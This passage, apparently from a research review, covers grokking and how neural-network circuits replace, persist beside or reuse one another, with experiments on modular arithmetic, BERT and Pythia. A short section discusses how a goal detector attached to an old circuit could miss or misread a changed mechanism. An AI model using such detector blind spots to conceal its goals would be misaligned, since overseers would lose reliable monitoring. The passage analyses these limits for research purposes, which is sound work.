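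Varma and colleagues tested this theory on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113. To measure each circuit's efficiency, they needed networks that contained only that circuit. They obtained pure memorizers by training on random labels, which follow no learnable rule. For pure generalizers, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the logits' size came from the waves of the known algorithm. As predicted, memorizers needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logit when the dataset was larger, and generalizers did not. But the results varied considerably with the random seed, and the most efficient memorizers could be more efficient than generalizers. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

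The theory also implies that the replacement can reverse. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing becomes the more efficient solution, and weight should move back to it. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued with random subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at 100%. On subsets of intermediate size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell only partway.

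Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, but these networks were given no new material. They lost a general rule that still gave the right answer to every remaining training question. As the theory predicts, final test accuracy depended sharply on subset size and hardly at all on weight decay strength. Most of the nine additional tasks showed the same pattern.

At the critical size, the theory allows either one circuit to take over completely, as with the penalty *G* + 4*M*, or the network to end up with a mixture of both, as with *G*² + 4*M*². A mixture would show up as semi-grokking, a late rise in test accuracy that stops well short of 100%. To look for it, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least 6 clearly ended in semi-grokking, one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs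 before they generalized fully. In one run on 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then reached 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues guess that training had produced a more efficient generalizing circuit, but they did not identify it.

Six runs out of 200 is weak evidence for stable mixtures, although the researchers chose sizes at which they expected only unusual seeds to produce a stable mixture. In the long runs, a similar network generalized from 1,532 pairs after 18 million epochs, which suggests that Nanda and colleagues' networks trained on 20% of the pairs, or about 2,550, may simply have needed more than 40,000 epochs.

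The critical dataset size can also vary for the same task. In one semi-grokking run, networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached about 70% test accuracy, but ungrokking networks kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because where training starts influences which circuits form. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also reports that wider transformers needed fewer examples to generalize, which the argument from adding one example does not explain.

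Other experiments also support a threshold. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), small transformers trained on less than a certain amount of data only memorized their modular addition examples. Above that amount, the number of steps to generalization fell from 3,500 to 500 as the data increased, while steps to memorization hardly changed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) also measured a threshold in how much of the task the training data cover.

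Results from a task with two kinds of facts suggest that the speed of grokking depends on how much of the data a rule can replace. Suppose a network learns who each person's mother is and where each person works, along with combined facts such as where Ann's mother works. It can store every combined fact or derive them from the basic ones. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that raising the ratio of combined to basic facts affected the speed of grokking, but adding more of both at the same ratio did not. This fits circuit efficiency. A memorizing circuit has to store every combined fact, whereas a circuit that derives them needs to store at most twice as many facts as there are basic ones. Adding data at a fixed ratio increases the amount both circuits must store by the same proportion.

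### Grokking without weight decay

The main problem with this explanation is that networks can grok without weight decay. The best-known run of Power and colleagues did so. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained a transformer on modular division without weight decay. Its training error disappeared after about 5,000 steps, but it generalized only after about 100,000. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on addition and subtraction while the weight norm rose throughout, and treats this as proof that grokking doesn't require a falling norm.

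Weight decay still makes a large difference in many set-ups. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned addition modulo 31 with Adam, a method that adapts the size of each weight's updates to its recent gradients. Within 15,000 epochs, no network grokked without weight decay, but every network with a nonzero weight decay of up to 0.003 did. A weight decay of 0.01 was too strong for the networks to fit even the training data.

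Varma and colleagues consider their explanation incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest that some other effect also favors efficient circuits and that the speed of the replacement depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. That would explain why weaker weight decay slows grokking but does not always prevent it. One candidate is the known tendency of gradient descent, in some networks, to gradually increase the gap between right and wrong logits relative to the weight norm, even without weight decay.

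This tendency may be too weak. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, cite an estimate that plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok this way with the usual loss. Researchers normally use Adam or its variants, so the estimate does not rule out the reply. But Varma and colleagues did not test the additional effect, and other researchers have since found more specific reasons why grokking usually fails without weight decay.

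### When rounding stops training

One of these reasons is the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In the standard 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, show how this affects the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. Once the right answer's logit exceeds all others by about 16, the computer rounds that answer's probability to exactly 1. The loss on that question becomes zero, and so does the gradient on the right answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

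Networks reach this point because they can keep lowering the loss by scaling up their logits, which in many networks only requires enlarging all the weights. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization the training updates pointed mainly in the direction that enlarges the weights. In the output layers, the similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means identical. On modular addition with certain amounts of data, networks without weight decay began to generalize but stopped when softmax collapse set in. They generalized further when the softmax used 64-bit arithmetic. With less data, the collapse came before test accuracy improved.

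Two interventions support this explanation. First, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, which prevented the rounding errors. Networks then grokked without weight decay on tasks where they had previously only memorized, although their weight norms rose substantially. Second, they removed the part of each update that only rescaled the existing weights. The networks then generalized without a long delay, and one reached 100% test accuracy on modular subtraction within 400 steps.

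Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps mainly by counteracting the growth of the weights. They attribute the delay to the fact that enlarging the logits at first lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the weight penalty. Other changes to the weights dominate only once this is no longer true. This explains why training gets stuck or delayed better than it explains why the general solution prevails once the obstacle is gone. Efficiency may still help explain why it prevails. If updates cannot simply enlarge the weights, the main way left to lower the loss is to get larger logits from weights of about the same size, as a more efficient circuit does. The runs with rising norms are harder to fit into the account of Varma and colleagues, because larger weights carried no penalty in those runs.

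Rounding can also restart training. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described slingshots, spikes in training loss that recur in long runs without weight decay and often accompany grokking. Liu and colleagues trace them to softmax collapse. After the collapse, the gradient for the right answer is zero, but those for the wrong answers are not, so the updates to the last layer no longer cancel out across the answers. The last layer and its input activations drift in opposite directions, each speeding up the other. Eventually the gap between the logits falls below the threshold on some questions, and the missing gradient returns. Because Adam takes relatively larger steps after a period of tiny gradients, the next update is about 50 times as large as the one before, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

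When Liu and colleagues computed only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, the spikes disappeared. In their runs on modular division, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that the spikes push the network out of its current solution and let it find one that generalizes better. This could explain some cases of grokking without weight decay. Slingshots cannot be necessary in general, because Varma and colleagues saw none in most of their experiments.

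### Does a large weight norm cause the delay?

In ordinary runs with weight decay, the norm falls before the network generalizes. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a substantial delay. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, and the runs in which it fell faster grokked sooner. But this correlation could arise even if the norm didn't affect the delay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also points to modular addition runs without weight decay in which the norm rose during the transition.

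Truong, Doan and colleagues therefore controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026). They first measured the norm at which a two-layer network normally grokked modular addition. Then they trained identical copies, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of this value. The networks grokked at every level between 0.85 and 1.15 times the normal norm, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for every 10% increase. A single rescaling had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

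The process therefore doesn't require a particular norm, although a large one slows it. This result is compatible with circuit efficiency, which concerns how a network divides its weights between circuits. In the worked example, maximizing the total logit with *G*² + 4*M*² fixed at 80 gives the same split of (8, 2). So even with a fixed norm, shifting weight to the generalizing circuit can lower the prediction loss. But Truong and colleagues did not intervene on the circuits, and their result depends on the set-up. Layer normalization altered the effect, and the delay at higher norms did not fully carry over to another task.

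### Why the general solution comes late

Varma and colleagues leave open why generalizing circuits take longer to form. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues offer an explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). At first, training is "lazy". The weights barely move from their random starting values, so the features that the inner layers compute stay nearly the same. The network fits the training data by combining these features, much as a linear model would. The features change to suit the task only later, in "rich" training.

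According to Kumar and colleagues, this leads to grokking if the initial features suit the task poorly, training starts in the lazy regime, and the dataset is of intermediate size. The last condition fits the results Nanda and colleagues got with different amounts of data. The explanation also suggests that moving a network out of the lazy regime from the start would avoid the delay. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) describes doing this with smaller initial weights or a scaled-down output, and experiments have confirmed that such changes remove the delay in various settings.

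The lazy-to-rich account and circuit efficiency can both be right. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects them with a mathematical analysis in which training quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly toward a solution with a smaller norm, fitting the data throughout. The worked example is a simple version of this drift, since every split with *G* + *M* = 10 fits the training data equally well. Slow feature learning explains the delay, and efficiency explains why the change lowers the total loss. Ungrokking is harder to explain with the lazy-to-rich account alone, because the network loses the rule after it has already learned suitable features.

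Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat the delay as a race between memorization and generalization. They trained transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime *p*, using half of all pairs. For each size, they measured how long a model took to generalize and, in separate runs, how long it took to memorize random labels containing the same amount of information. Small models generalized before they could have memorized, so they showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. Larger models memorized faster, and above a certain size they memorized before they generalized. The size at which the two times crossed correlated closely with the size of the smallest model that grokked in all ten runs, although grokking actually began at sizes about 32% below the prediction.

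A larger prime means more training data, which take longer to memorize. Song and Ye fitted formulas for the two times to primes from 97 to 139 and extended them to larger ones. The formulas predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently beyond a prime of about 168, because memorization would never come first. They found five cases of consistent grokking above this limit, at primes 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. All five lie within the prediction's 95% interval of 149 to 193, so they contradict the exact limit but not the general trend.

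The trend also agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that networks working modulo 401 generalized without a delay. Similarly, Prieto and colleagues removed the delay in modular addition by encoding each number as 14 binary digits, which made the data harder to memorize. But a difference in learning speed can only explain whether a memorizing circuit forms first. Another factor, such as efficiency, must explain why training later replaces that circuit.

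### Grokking as simplification

Other explanations describe the replacement as a move to a simpler network. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) argues that the weight norm is an inadequate measure of complexity, and instead estimates complexity by how far a network can be compressed. De Mello Koch and Ghosh propose that learning starts with fast curve-fitting, followed by slow compression in which the hidden layers lose input information that isn't needed for the answer.

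In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for simplification in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They copied the activations of individual attention heads from one question to another and measured how much the answer changed. After 1,000 steps, influential heads were scattered across all layers. After 100,000 steps, they were concentrated in the first and last thirds of the network, and skipping the heads in the middle third had almost no effect on accuracy.

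Zhang and colleagues also estimated the length of the shortest program that could generate the network's weights. Shrinking the weights might lower this estimate by itself, so the researchers first sorted each layer's weights into four equally large groups by value and used only the pattern of groups. The estimate stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply as the network generalized, so the weights had become more regular as well as smaller.

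The paper concludes that simplification drives grokking, but its measurements only show that the two happen together. A circuit built from a few waves has regular weights, so the complexity estimate would probably fall whatever caused the network to adopt that circuit. Ungrokking also shows that training does not always lead toward the general rule, since networks that have learned the rule return to stored answers when they keep training on only a few hundred examples. Simplicity can explain this only if a short list of stored answers counts as simpler than the rule. The explanation would then need the same comparison between the two solutions, and the same dependence on dataset size, as the one based on circuit efficiency.

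## Does the old circuit disappear, persist, or become part of the new one?

The efficiency model, in which the old circuit either vanishes or keeps a small share of the output, assumes that the old and new circuits share no parts. But in trained networks, training can remove the old circuit, keep it for a few inputs, reuse its parts in the new one, or spread the same computation over more neurons. A detector attached to the old circuit would have something different left to measure in each case.

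### A few neurons take over

The old circuit disappears most clearly in sparse parity, the kind of task that Pearce and colleagues used with thirty digits. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) gave their networks forty inputs, each either 1 or −1. The correct output was the product of three of these inputs, and the networks had to use 1,000 examples to work out which three. The networks had one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons each, and they grokked during training with weight decay.

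Merrill and colleagues deleted neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, to find out which ones produced the output at a given checkpoint. They kept the smallest set that still gave the same predictions as the whole network. This set shrank by orders of magnitude at the moment test accuracy jumped. In the finished networks it contained six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, so a network can use one neuron for each combination. The researchers also constructed a six-neuron solution by hand and suspect that the trained networks use something similar, but they did not confirm it.

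Merrill and colleagues then followed the final six or eight neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, these neurons had about the same average weight norm as the rest. They then grew rapidly while the other neurons slowly decayed, most of them to nearly zero. The neurons that had dominated during memorization grew slightly before the jump and died out after it. The researchers also tested how well each group alone could reproduce the whole network's test predictions. The small group came to match those predictions fully at the jump, and the remaining neurons matched them less and less well afterwards.

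However, the old circuit did more than memorize. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition and division. Before grokking, the division network got almost no test questions right, but the addition network got some. Its score matched the share of test questions whose reversed form was in the training data, such as 4 + 5 when the network had trained on 5 + 4. The network had apparently already learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

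*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) tracks when the old circuit disappears in twenty networks that learned a group operation. It splits each network's logits into a part with the structure of the group and a remainder, which early in training accounts for the memorized answers. In the median run, the main component of the general solution first overtook the sign representation, then the memorizing remainder reached zero, and finally test accuracy finished rising. All three events came near the end of the delay before generalization, so the old circuit kept contributing until shortly before the network generalized.

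In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) took a network that had memorized its training data and searched for connections to delete, leaving all remaining weights unchanged. The pruned network generalized. This shows that the memorizing network contained suitable connections, but not that the general circuit was already at work under the memorizing one, because the same search method can find well-performing subnetworks in networks with random weights.

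Another experiment by Minegishi and colleagues shows that the choice of connections matters. They deleted the smallest weights of a network that had grokked addition modulo 67, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained it again. Test accuracy then rose almost together with training accuracy. Neither full networks with the same initial weight norm nor networks pruned to the same size by other methods generalized faster. Connections selected before the original network had generalized did not lead to full generalization, which suggests that the useful structure forms during the transition.

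### Memorized errors beside a general rule

A memorizing circuit can survive if it produces answers that the general rule cannot. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of all additions modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs. They replaced the answers to 35% of these pairs with random numbers, so a network could fit those roughly 1,650 pairs only by memorizing them.

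Without weight decay or any other form of regularization (pressure toward simpler solutions), the networks reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly all test questions right.

Doshi and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron that takes part in the general solution has weights that form a wave, so they scored each neuron by how strongly its weights concentrate on one frequency. If *u*₁, *u*₂, … are the sizes of the different waves in a set of weights, the score is

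Σ *u*⁴ / (Σ *u*²)²

This score equals 1 for a single wave and 1/97 for an even mixture of all frequencies. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores.

When the researchers deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest scores, accuracy on the mislabeled pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on the test pairs and the correctly labeled training pairs stayed high. When they started with the highest scores, test accuracy fell but the network kept reproducing the memorized errors. The low-scoring neurons were thus largely responsible for memorization, and the high-scoring ones for generalization.

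Regularization reduced or eliminated the memorized errors. The networks reproduced only some of the wrong answers under moderate weight decay, and under strong weight decay they reproduced none and gave the true sum instead, even though training penalized this. Nearly all neurons in these networks had high scores. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect. The general solution can tolerate dropout because several neurons share each frequency, while a memorized answer may depend on a few particular neurons.

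Doshi and colleagues say that weight decay and dropout convert memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. But their main evidence compares finished networks trained with different settings, which can't show what happened to an individual neuron during training.

Batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's activation and multiplies it by a learned factor, left the number of low-scoring neurons about the same. The network learned small factors for these neurons and large ones for the high-scoring neurons, so the memorizing circuit remained but had little influence on the output. These results come from simple networks. In one-layer transformers and deeper networks, only weight decay fully removed the memorized errors.

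The order of events also differed from ordinary grokking. Networks with regularization first reached high accuracy on both training and test data, and later their training accuracy suddenly dropped from 100% to about the share of correct labels. The test answers stayed right, unlike in the cleanup phase of modular addition, and the removal of the memorizing circuit was visible only on the mislabeled training pairs. Circuit efficiency does not fully explain this removal, because no other circuit could supply the wrong labels. Weight decay had to be strong enough that the benefit of a smaller weight norm outweighed the increase in prediction loss.

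### General behavior built on a shortcut

The networks trained on sparse parity and corrupted addition were small and started from random weights. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) asked in *The Heuristic Core* whether competing circuits also explain how a pretrained language model learns to generalize. They studied BERT, an early language model with 144 attention heads, while training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

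The MNLI training data allow a shortcut: if two sentences share many words, the second usually follows from the first. But "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor". A test set called HANS includes such misleading cases, and a model that relies on shared words gets nearly all of them wrong. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions levels off early in training, while its accuracy on the misleading cases starts to rise much later, a pattern that outwardly resembles grokking.

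If one circuit had displaced another, the subnetworks that generalize should share few heads with those that don't. The model should also need fewer components as it generalizes, as happened in sparse parity. Bhaskar and colleagues checked both predictions by searching for subsets of heads that reproduce the model's outputs. They replaced each deleted head's activations with their average, and repeated the search from twelve random starting points.

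The subnetworks with half of the components deleted all came within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on misleading sentences with "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Those with 70% deleted still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed on almost all the misleading cases.

Both predictions of the competing-circuits explanation failed. Nine heads appeared in all the subnetworks, whether or not they generalized. Twelve random selections the size of these subnetworks would almost never share even one head. The same nine heads also appeared when the researchers pruned a checkpoint from just before the model began to generalize. The number of components needed to match the model on the misleading cases rose steeply as the model generalized.

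Four of the nine heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, as expected of heads that serve the shortcut. One might therefore expect deleting them to make the model more careful. The table gives results for three of the nine heads, and its misleading cases include only sentences that swap the subject and object.

| Heads deleted | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on swapped sentences |
|---|---|---|
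| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| All three | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Without the three heads, the model accepted nearly all of the false conclusions, although it did almost as well as before on ordinary questions. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the heads BERT adds later depend on the simple features that the early heads compute. For example, detecting a changed word order first requires identifying which words the sentences share. Not all nine heads help in this way, since deleting one in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" sentences from 33.0% to 41.1%.

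The search could have deleted BERT's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, but it never did, so the evidence for and against separate circuits concerns only attention heads. Pretraining may also make reuse more likely. On a second task, recognizing questions with the same meaning, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them were among the nine from the first task. These heads may have compared words before the additional training began, whereas a grokking network has no such features to start from. The main results also held for RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other language models of that period, but Bhaskar and colleagues caution against assuming they apply to models with 7 billion parameters or more.

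### A change of strategy with shared parts

BERT kept its early heads and added to them. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one strategy did replace another, but half of the circuit hardly changed. Earlier research had found that in-context learning, the ability to solve a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights, can appear during training and later fade.

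Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. The network received two labeled drawings of different characters and then had to label a third drawing. The third drawing always showed one of the first two characters, usually drawn by a different person. There were 12,800 characters, and each kept the same label throughout training.

A network can solve this task by in-context learning, which means finding the earlier drawing that matches the new one and copying the label next to it. The strategy that eventually became dominant, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning, also copies a label from the input. The network has stored in its weights which label belongs to the new character, and it looks for that label in the input, no matter which drawing the label is next to. Unlike plain recall, this works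 only if the right label is present in the input.

Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence, so the researchers needed other inputs to distinguish them. In one test, they swapped the two labels. A network that uses in-context learning follows the swapped labels, while one that relies on stored labels gives the label from training. Early on, the network followed the swapped labels. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present and the balance gradually shifted toward stored labels. By the end, the network nearly always gave the stored label.

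For in-context learning, first-layer heads copied information about each drawing to the label that followed it, and second-layer heads found the label with the matching drawing and copied it to the output. After the switch, most of the change was in the first layer, where heads attended to their own position instead of the previous one. The second layer still found a label and copied it.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the final network's, the combined networks behaved like the earlier checkpoints, except for those from the very start of training. This was true even for checkpoints that relied on in-context learning, a strategy the final network no longer used. Keeping the first layer from one checkpoint and taking the second from later ones also preserved the strategy of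 the checkpoint that supplied the first layer.

The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all, even though training later abandons it. When the researchers assigned new labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run. To test whether that layer helped only because it had once served in-context learning, they trained another network on data that only the stored-label strategy could solve. Its second layer also helped, but only if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences.

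They summarize these interactions in a small mathematical model. In slightly simplified notation, training minimizes

*L* = (*L*₁ + μ) · *L*₂ + α · ‖**a**‖² · ‖**d**‖²

Here *L*₁ and *L*₂ measure how far in-context learning and its rival are from complete. Both depend on shared parts. The vector **a** is the part that only in-context learning uses, and **d** is the part that only its rival uses. If μ is positive, only completing the rival can bring the total to zero. The last term penalizes the network for keeping both **a** and **d**. In-context learning forms first because **a** has fewer numbers to learn, but the growth of **d** later drives **a** back to zero. If μ is zero, both strategies are equally good in the end, and the one that forms faster stays.

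This suggested a way to make in-context learning persist. In-context learning might be at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of the same character, so Singh and colleagues made the relevant drawing in the context identical to the one the network had to label. In-context learning then appeared and did not fade. It also showed no sign of decline in a larger transformer with twelve layers, although that is weaker evidence because it had not faded completely there with the original data either.

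### The same algorithm on more neurons

A circuit can also change while its strategy stays the same. *Grokking Can Be Steered* examines how many neurons carry out the general solution for addition modulo 31, in a network with 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. With ordinary training, some neurons receive much smaller gradients than others. Weight decay outweighs what these neurons learn, leaving about 84 of the 256 nearly unused. The paper's alternative training rule rescales the gradients of all neurons in the layer to the same length without changing their directions.

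The paper measures how evenly the layer shares the work by what it calls participation. If *a* is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights and *n* is the number of neurons, participation is

(Σ *a*)² / (*n* · Σ *a*²)

The measure equals 1 if all neurons have outgoing weights of the same size and 1/*n* if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. In the main test, networks trained for 20,000 epochs with one rule, then for another 30,000 with the same rule or the other one.

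| First rule | Second rule | Participation before | Participation after | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.61 | 99.7% |
| Ordinary | Equalized | 0.61 | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Equalized | Equalized | 0.99 | 0.99 | 97.5% |
| Equalized | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.72 | 99.0% |

Switching networks from the ordinary gradient rule to equalized gradients spread an existing circuit over almost the whole layer, but final test accuracy was the same as in networks that kept the ordinary rule. In a separate run, most of the change took 300 epochs. Switching from equalized gradients to the ordinary rule changed the circuit more slowly, and the change was still incomplete after 30,000 epochs. Test accuracy also ended slightly higher than in networks that kept equalized gradients, so behavior was not quite the same in that direction.

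Outgoing weights alone could be misleading, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. The paper therefore also measured how much deleting each neuron changed the right answer's logit. By this measure, participation rose from 0.40 to 0.72 after the switch to equalized gradients, so the output did depend on more neurons. The algorithm appears to be the same under both rules. In networks trained with either rule from the start, a formula made of the Clock's waves gave the right answer to every test question, and an additional check ruled out the Pizza.

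Without a switch, participation was still 0.61 under the ordinary rule and 0.99 under the equalized one after 200,000 epochs. But participation is a single number for the whole layer, so it would stay the same if two neurons exchanged roles. The long runs therefore show that the circuit kept its size, but they are weaker evidence that each neuron kept its role.

The rearrangement did slow the learning of a new task. Networks that had switched to equalized gradients took an average of 1,052 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 608 for those that had kept the ordinary rule. Further experiments suggest that much of the difference comes from the nearly unused neurons, which a network can recruit for a new task.

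### What a detector would find

None of these experiments included a goal detector, but they indicate how one built on the old circuit would behave. After a displacement like the one in sparse parity, the old neurons have almost no weight left, so the detector's signal would fade, and a researcher could easily misread this as the loss of the goal. The fading may also come too late to serve as a warning, because the old circuit can stay active until shortly before the replacement is complete.

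If the old circuit coexists with the new one, the detector keeps working but applies to fewer inputs. In the networks of Doshi and colleagues, it would correctly identify the neurons behind the memorized errors, but we would learn little from them about how the network answers other questions. With batch normalization, a detector that reads activations before the learned factors are applied could also still pick up a strong signal from neurons that barely affect the output.

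When a new mechanism reuses parts of the old one, even a careful check can mislead. In BERT, a detector for the word-matching heads would still find them active after the model had learned to handle misleading sentences. Deleting them would confirm that the model needs them, but it now also uses them to reject conclusions that the shortcut would accept. In the network of Singh and colleagues, the second-layer heads attend to the right label under both strategies on ordinary training sequences, so a detector there could miss the switch, while one that tracked attention in the first layer would detect it.

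After a rearrangement, the old neurons still take part in the computation but do a smaller share of it. A detector calibrated on the earlier checkpoint could show a weaker circuit even though the network still uses the same algorithm and has the same test accuracy.

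## Are circuits replaced in the same way when language models are trained?

In grokking, a small network trains on the same examples thousands of times. Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text and sees most of that text only once. The model keeps improving during pretraining, so its overall behavior keeps changing. However, its performance on one narrow task can stay the same while the circuit for that task changes.

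Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion weights, far smaller than current commercial models. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, from before the first training step to step 143,000, when the model has trained on about 300 billion tokens. Researchers can therefore follow one circuit through training at several model sizes.

### New heads for the same algorithm

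*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks through these checkpoints, looking most closely at indirect object identification. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", because John is the giver. The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", averaged over 70 such sentences.

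Other researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 Small, an older language model, solves this task. Pythia models use a similar circuit, in which several types of attention head build on one another's output.

| Type of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Induction and duplicate-token heads | detect that John has occurred before |
| S-inhibition heads | pass this on and steer the name movers away from John |
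| Name-mover heads | attend to Mary and copy the name to the output |
| Copy-suppression heads | lower the logit for John |

In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, individual heads took on and lost these roles during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one after about 30 billion. Heads also changed roles on another task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This task uses successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its role toward the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. The model's scores on both tasks stayed roughly level.

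To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the name circuit depended on the step before. For example, name movers should depend on S-inhibition heads. The researchers overwrote the output of the S-inhibition heads only where the name movers read it, and recorded how much this changed the final score. They then did the same for all the earlier heads that feed the name movers, and divided the two effects:

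dependence = effect of cutting off the S-inhibition heads / effect of cutting off all earlier heads

If the first intervention lowered the score by 3 and the second by 4, the dependence would be 75%. Similar tests covered the step from induction and duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads, and the direct effect of name movers and copy-suppression heads on the output. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the results were stable once the circuit had formed and did not shift sharply when heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output.

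These tests can recognize an old algorithm in new heads because the researchers selected the heads again at each checkpoint, based on their function rather than their position. If the model had switched to an entirely different algorithm, the percentages should have collapsed. The tests are weaker evidence against a partial change, because a dependence of 50% means other heads could still be performing much of the task in a different way.

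Behavior was unchanged only on average over 70 sentences, and the model was still getting better at predicting other text. Tigges and colleagues also expect that results may differ for harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways. Results varied even among their four tasks. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" after a name had a significant change in its components late in training. Larger models generally had more stable circuits.

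### A mistake that the overall loss hides

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined how Pythia models learn the same naming task in the first few thousand training steps, and found a stage at which the models prefer the wrong name. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million weights gave the right name the higher logit in 31.7% of prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. All nine additional training runs at this size went through the same dip.

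The mistake did not show in the model's overall loss, which fell steadily on a fixed sample of text from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. It would also have been hard to see in text the model wrote, because the model gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4% and the right name 1.2%. Finding it required comparing the two names' probabilities directly.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the mistake to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing these heads' output with their average output on prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80. When they changed which name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved toward the new name.

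Head 9 in layer 8, which later corrects the mistake, was almost inactive at this point. In the finished model, it directs 93% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. At step 2,000 it directed less than 1% of its attention there, and by step 3,000 it directed 85%. To test whether this head mattered, the researchers copied its final weights into the checkpoint from step 2,000 and changed nothing else. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, closing about 35% of the gap to its final value, and the right name had the higher logit in 69% of prompts. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in a model with 410 million weights and 40% in one with a billion.

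Another intervention shows that a single checkpoint can be misleading. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second mention of the repeated name with random numbers, the logit difference rose by 0.92 at step 2,000 but fell by 4.13 in the finished model. The information at that position hurt the model's answers early in training but was essential to them by the end. They saw related reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, another openly released language model, but did not show that the same kinds of heads caused them.

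The model's answers to the naming prompts went from mostly wrong to almost always right because a second computation grew strong enough to outweigh an earlier one. Since the behavior changed, this is not a case of mechanism replacement at constant behavior. The change was hidden only in the average loss, to which such prompts contribute very little.

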